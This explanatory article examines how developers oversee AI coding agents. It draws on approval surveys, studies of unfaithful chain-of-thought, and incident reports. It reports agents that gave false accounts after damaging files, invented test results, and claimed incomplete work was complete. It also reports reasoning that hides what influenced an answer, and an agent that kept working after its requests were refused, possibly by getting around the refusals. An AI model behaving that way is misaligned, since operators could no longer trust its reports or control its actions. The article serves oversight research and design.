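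Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily as careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including deleting files and reading passwords or other secrets. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. A command can destroy data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code can't make up for a careless approval.

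Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This is most likely because people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and see more prompts, although the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who looked at the exact changes an agent had made to the code were more careful about approving four of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported by people who chose to take part, so they show which habits go together but not what causes them.

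### Whether the agent's own account is reliable

An approval prompt could also include the agent's reasons. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is usually plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator can't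 assume that a longer explanation is more complete.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models tended to give the same answer to both, with a coherent argument each time, which suggests that the arguments did not produce the answers. This happened in 13% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

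Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on one test and very well on the other because the tests measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted how often explanations omitted an outside influence that had definitely changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often contradictions appeared in responses to ordinary questions. An operator might therefore read many faithful explanations and still get no warning in the rare case where something in a web page or file has changed what the agent does. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages don't describe current agents.

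Agents also describe what they have done, which is easier to check than why they did it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or exposed files or were able to do so. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the damage in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. People publish the failures that upset them, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary sessions, but they do show that an agent's message is least useful when something has gone wrong and the agent hasn't detected it.

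The surveys suggest that milder versions are common. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, but 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

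### The agent's account and the record of its actions

Software outside the language model can record which commands ran, which files they read and changed, and where data went. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, an agent ordering a pizza and side dishes reported that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the report, but the cart in the browser contained two items.

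For the invoice file, an operator might see any of these:

| Information | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | "This is the report for the auditor" | Whatever the agent omits or gets wrong |
| A log of actions | The agent copied raw rows at one step and now wants to send the file | The connection, unless the operator finds it |
| A consequence statement built from the log | The file comes from raw rows and would go to the auditor | Anything the software failed to record |
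| The file itself | The rows that the auditor would receive | Where they came from, and a few wrong rows among thousands |

A routine command to build a program can also change files elsewhere on the computer, and a log that contains only the command would not show this. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that records what each command does to files and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. Agents that could see this record detected and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before.

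Holding changes back lets the operator judge the results once, at the end, instead of predicting what each command will do. It can't help with actions that take effect immediately outside the computer. Nobody can recall the invoice rows once the auditor has them, so the operator still has to decide on that request beforehand.

Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did, although 58% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' permission questions wanted logs they could consult later. A long log also has the drawback Hossain and colleagues found, that people have to piece together the relevant steps themselves.

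A record can show that the agent copied the raw rows, but not whether the agent misread the instruction or judged that the auditor would need them. The operator can refuse the request without knowing the reason, because the restriction and the contents of the file are sufficient grounds. The reason matters afterwards, when the operator has to decide whether to correct one instruction or stop the agent altogether. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. The agent's explanation might have helped, but only a record of its later actions could have confirmed it.
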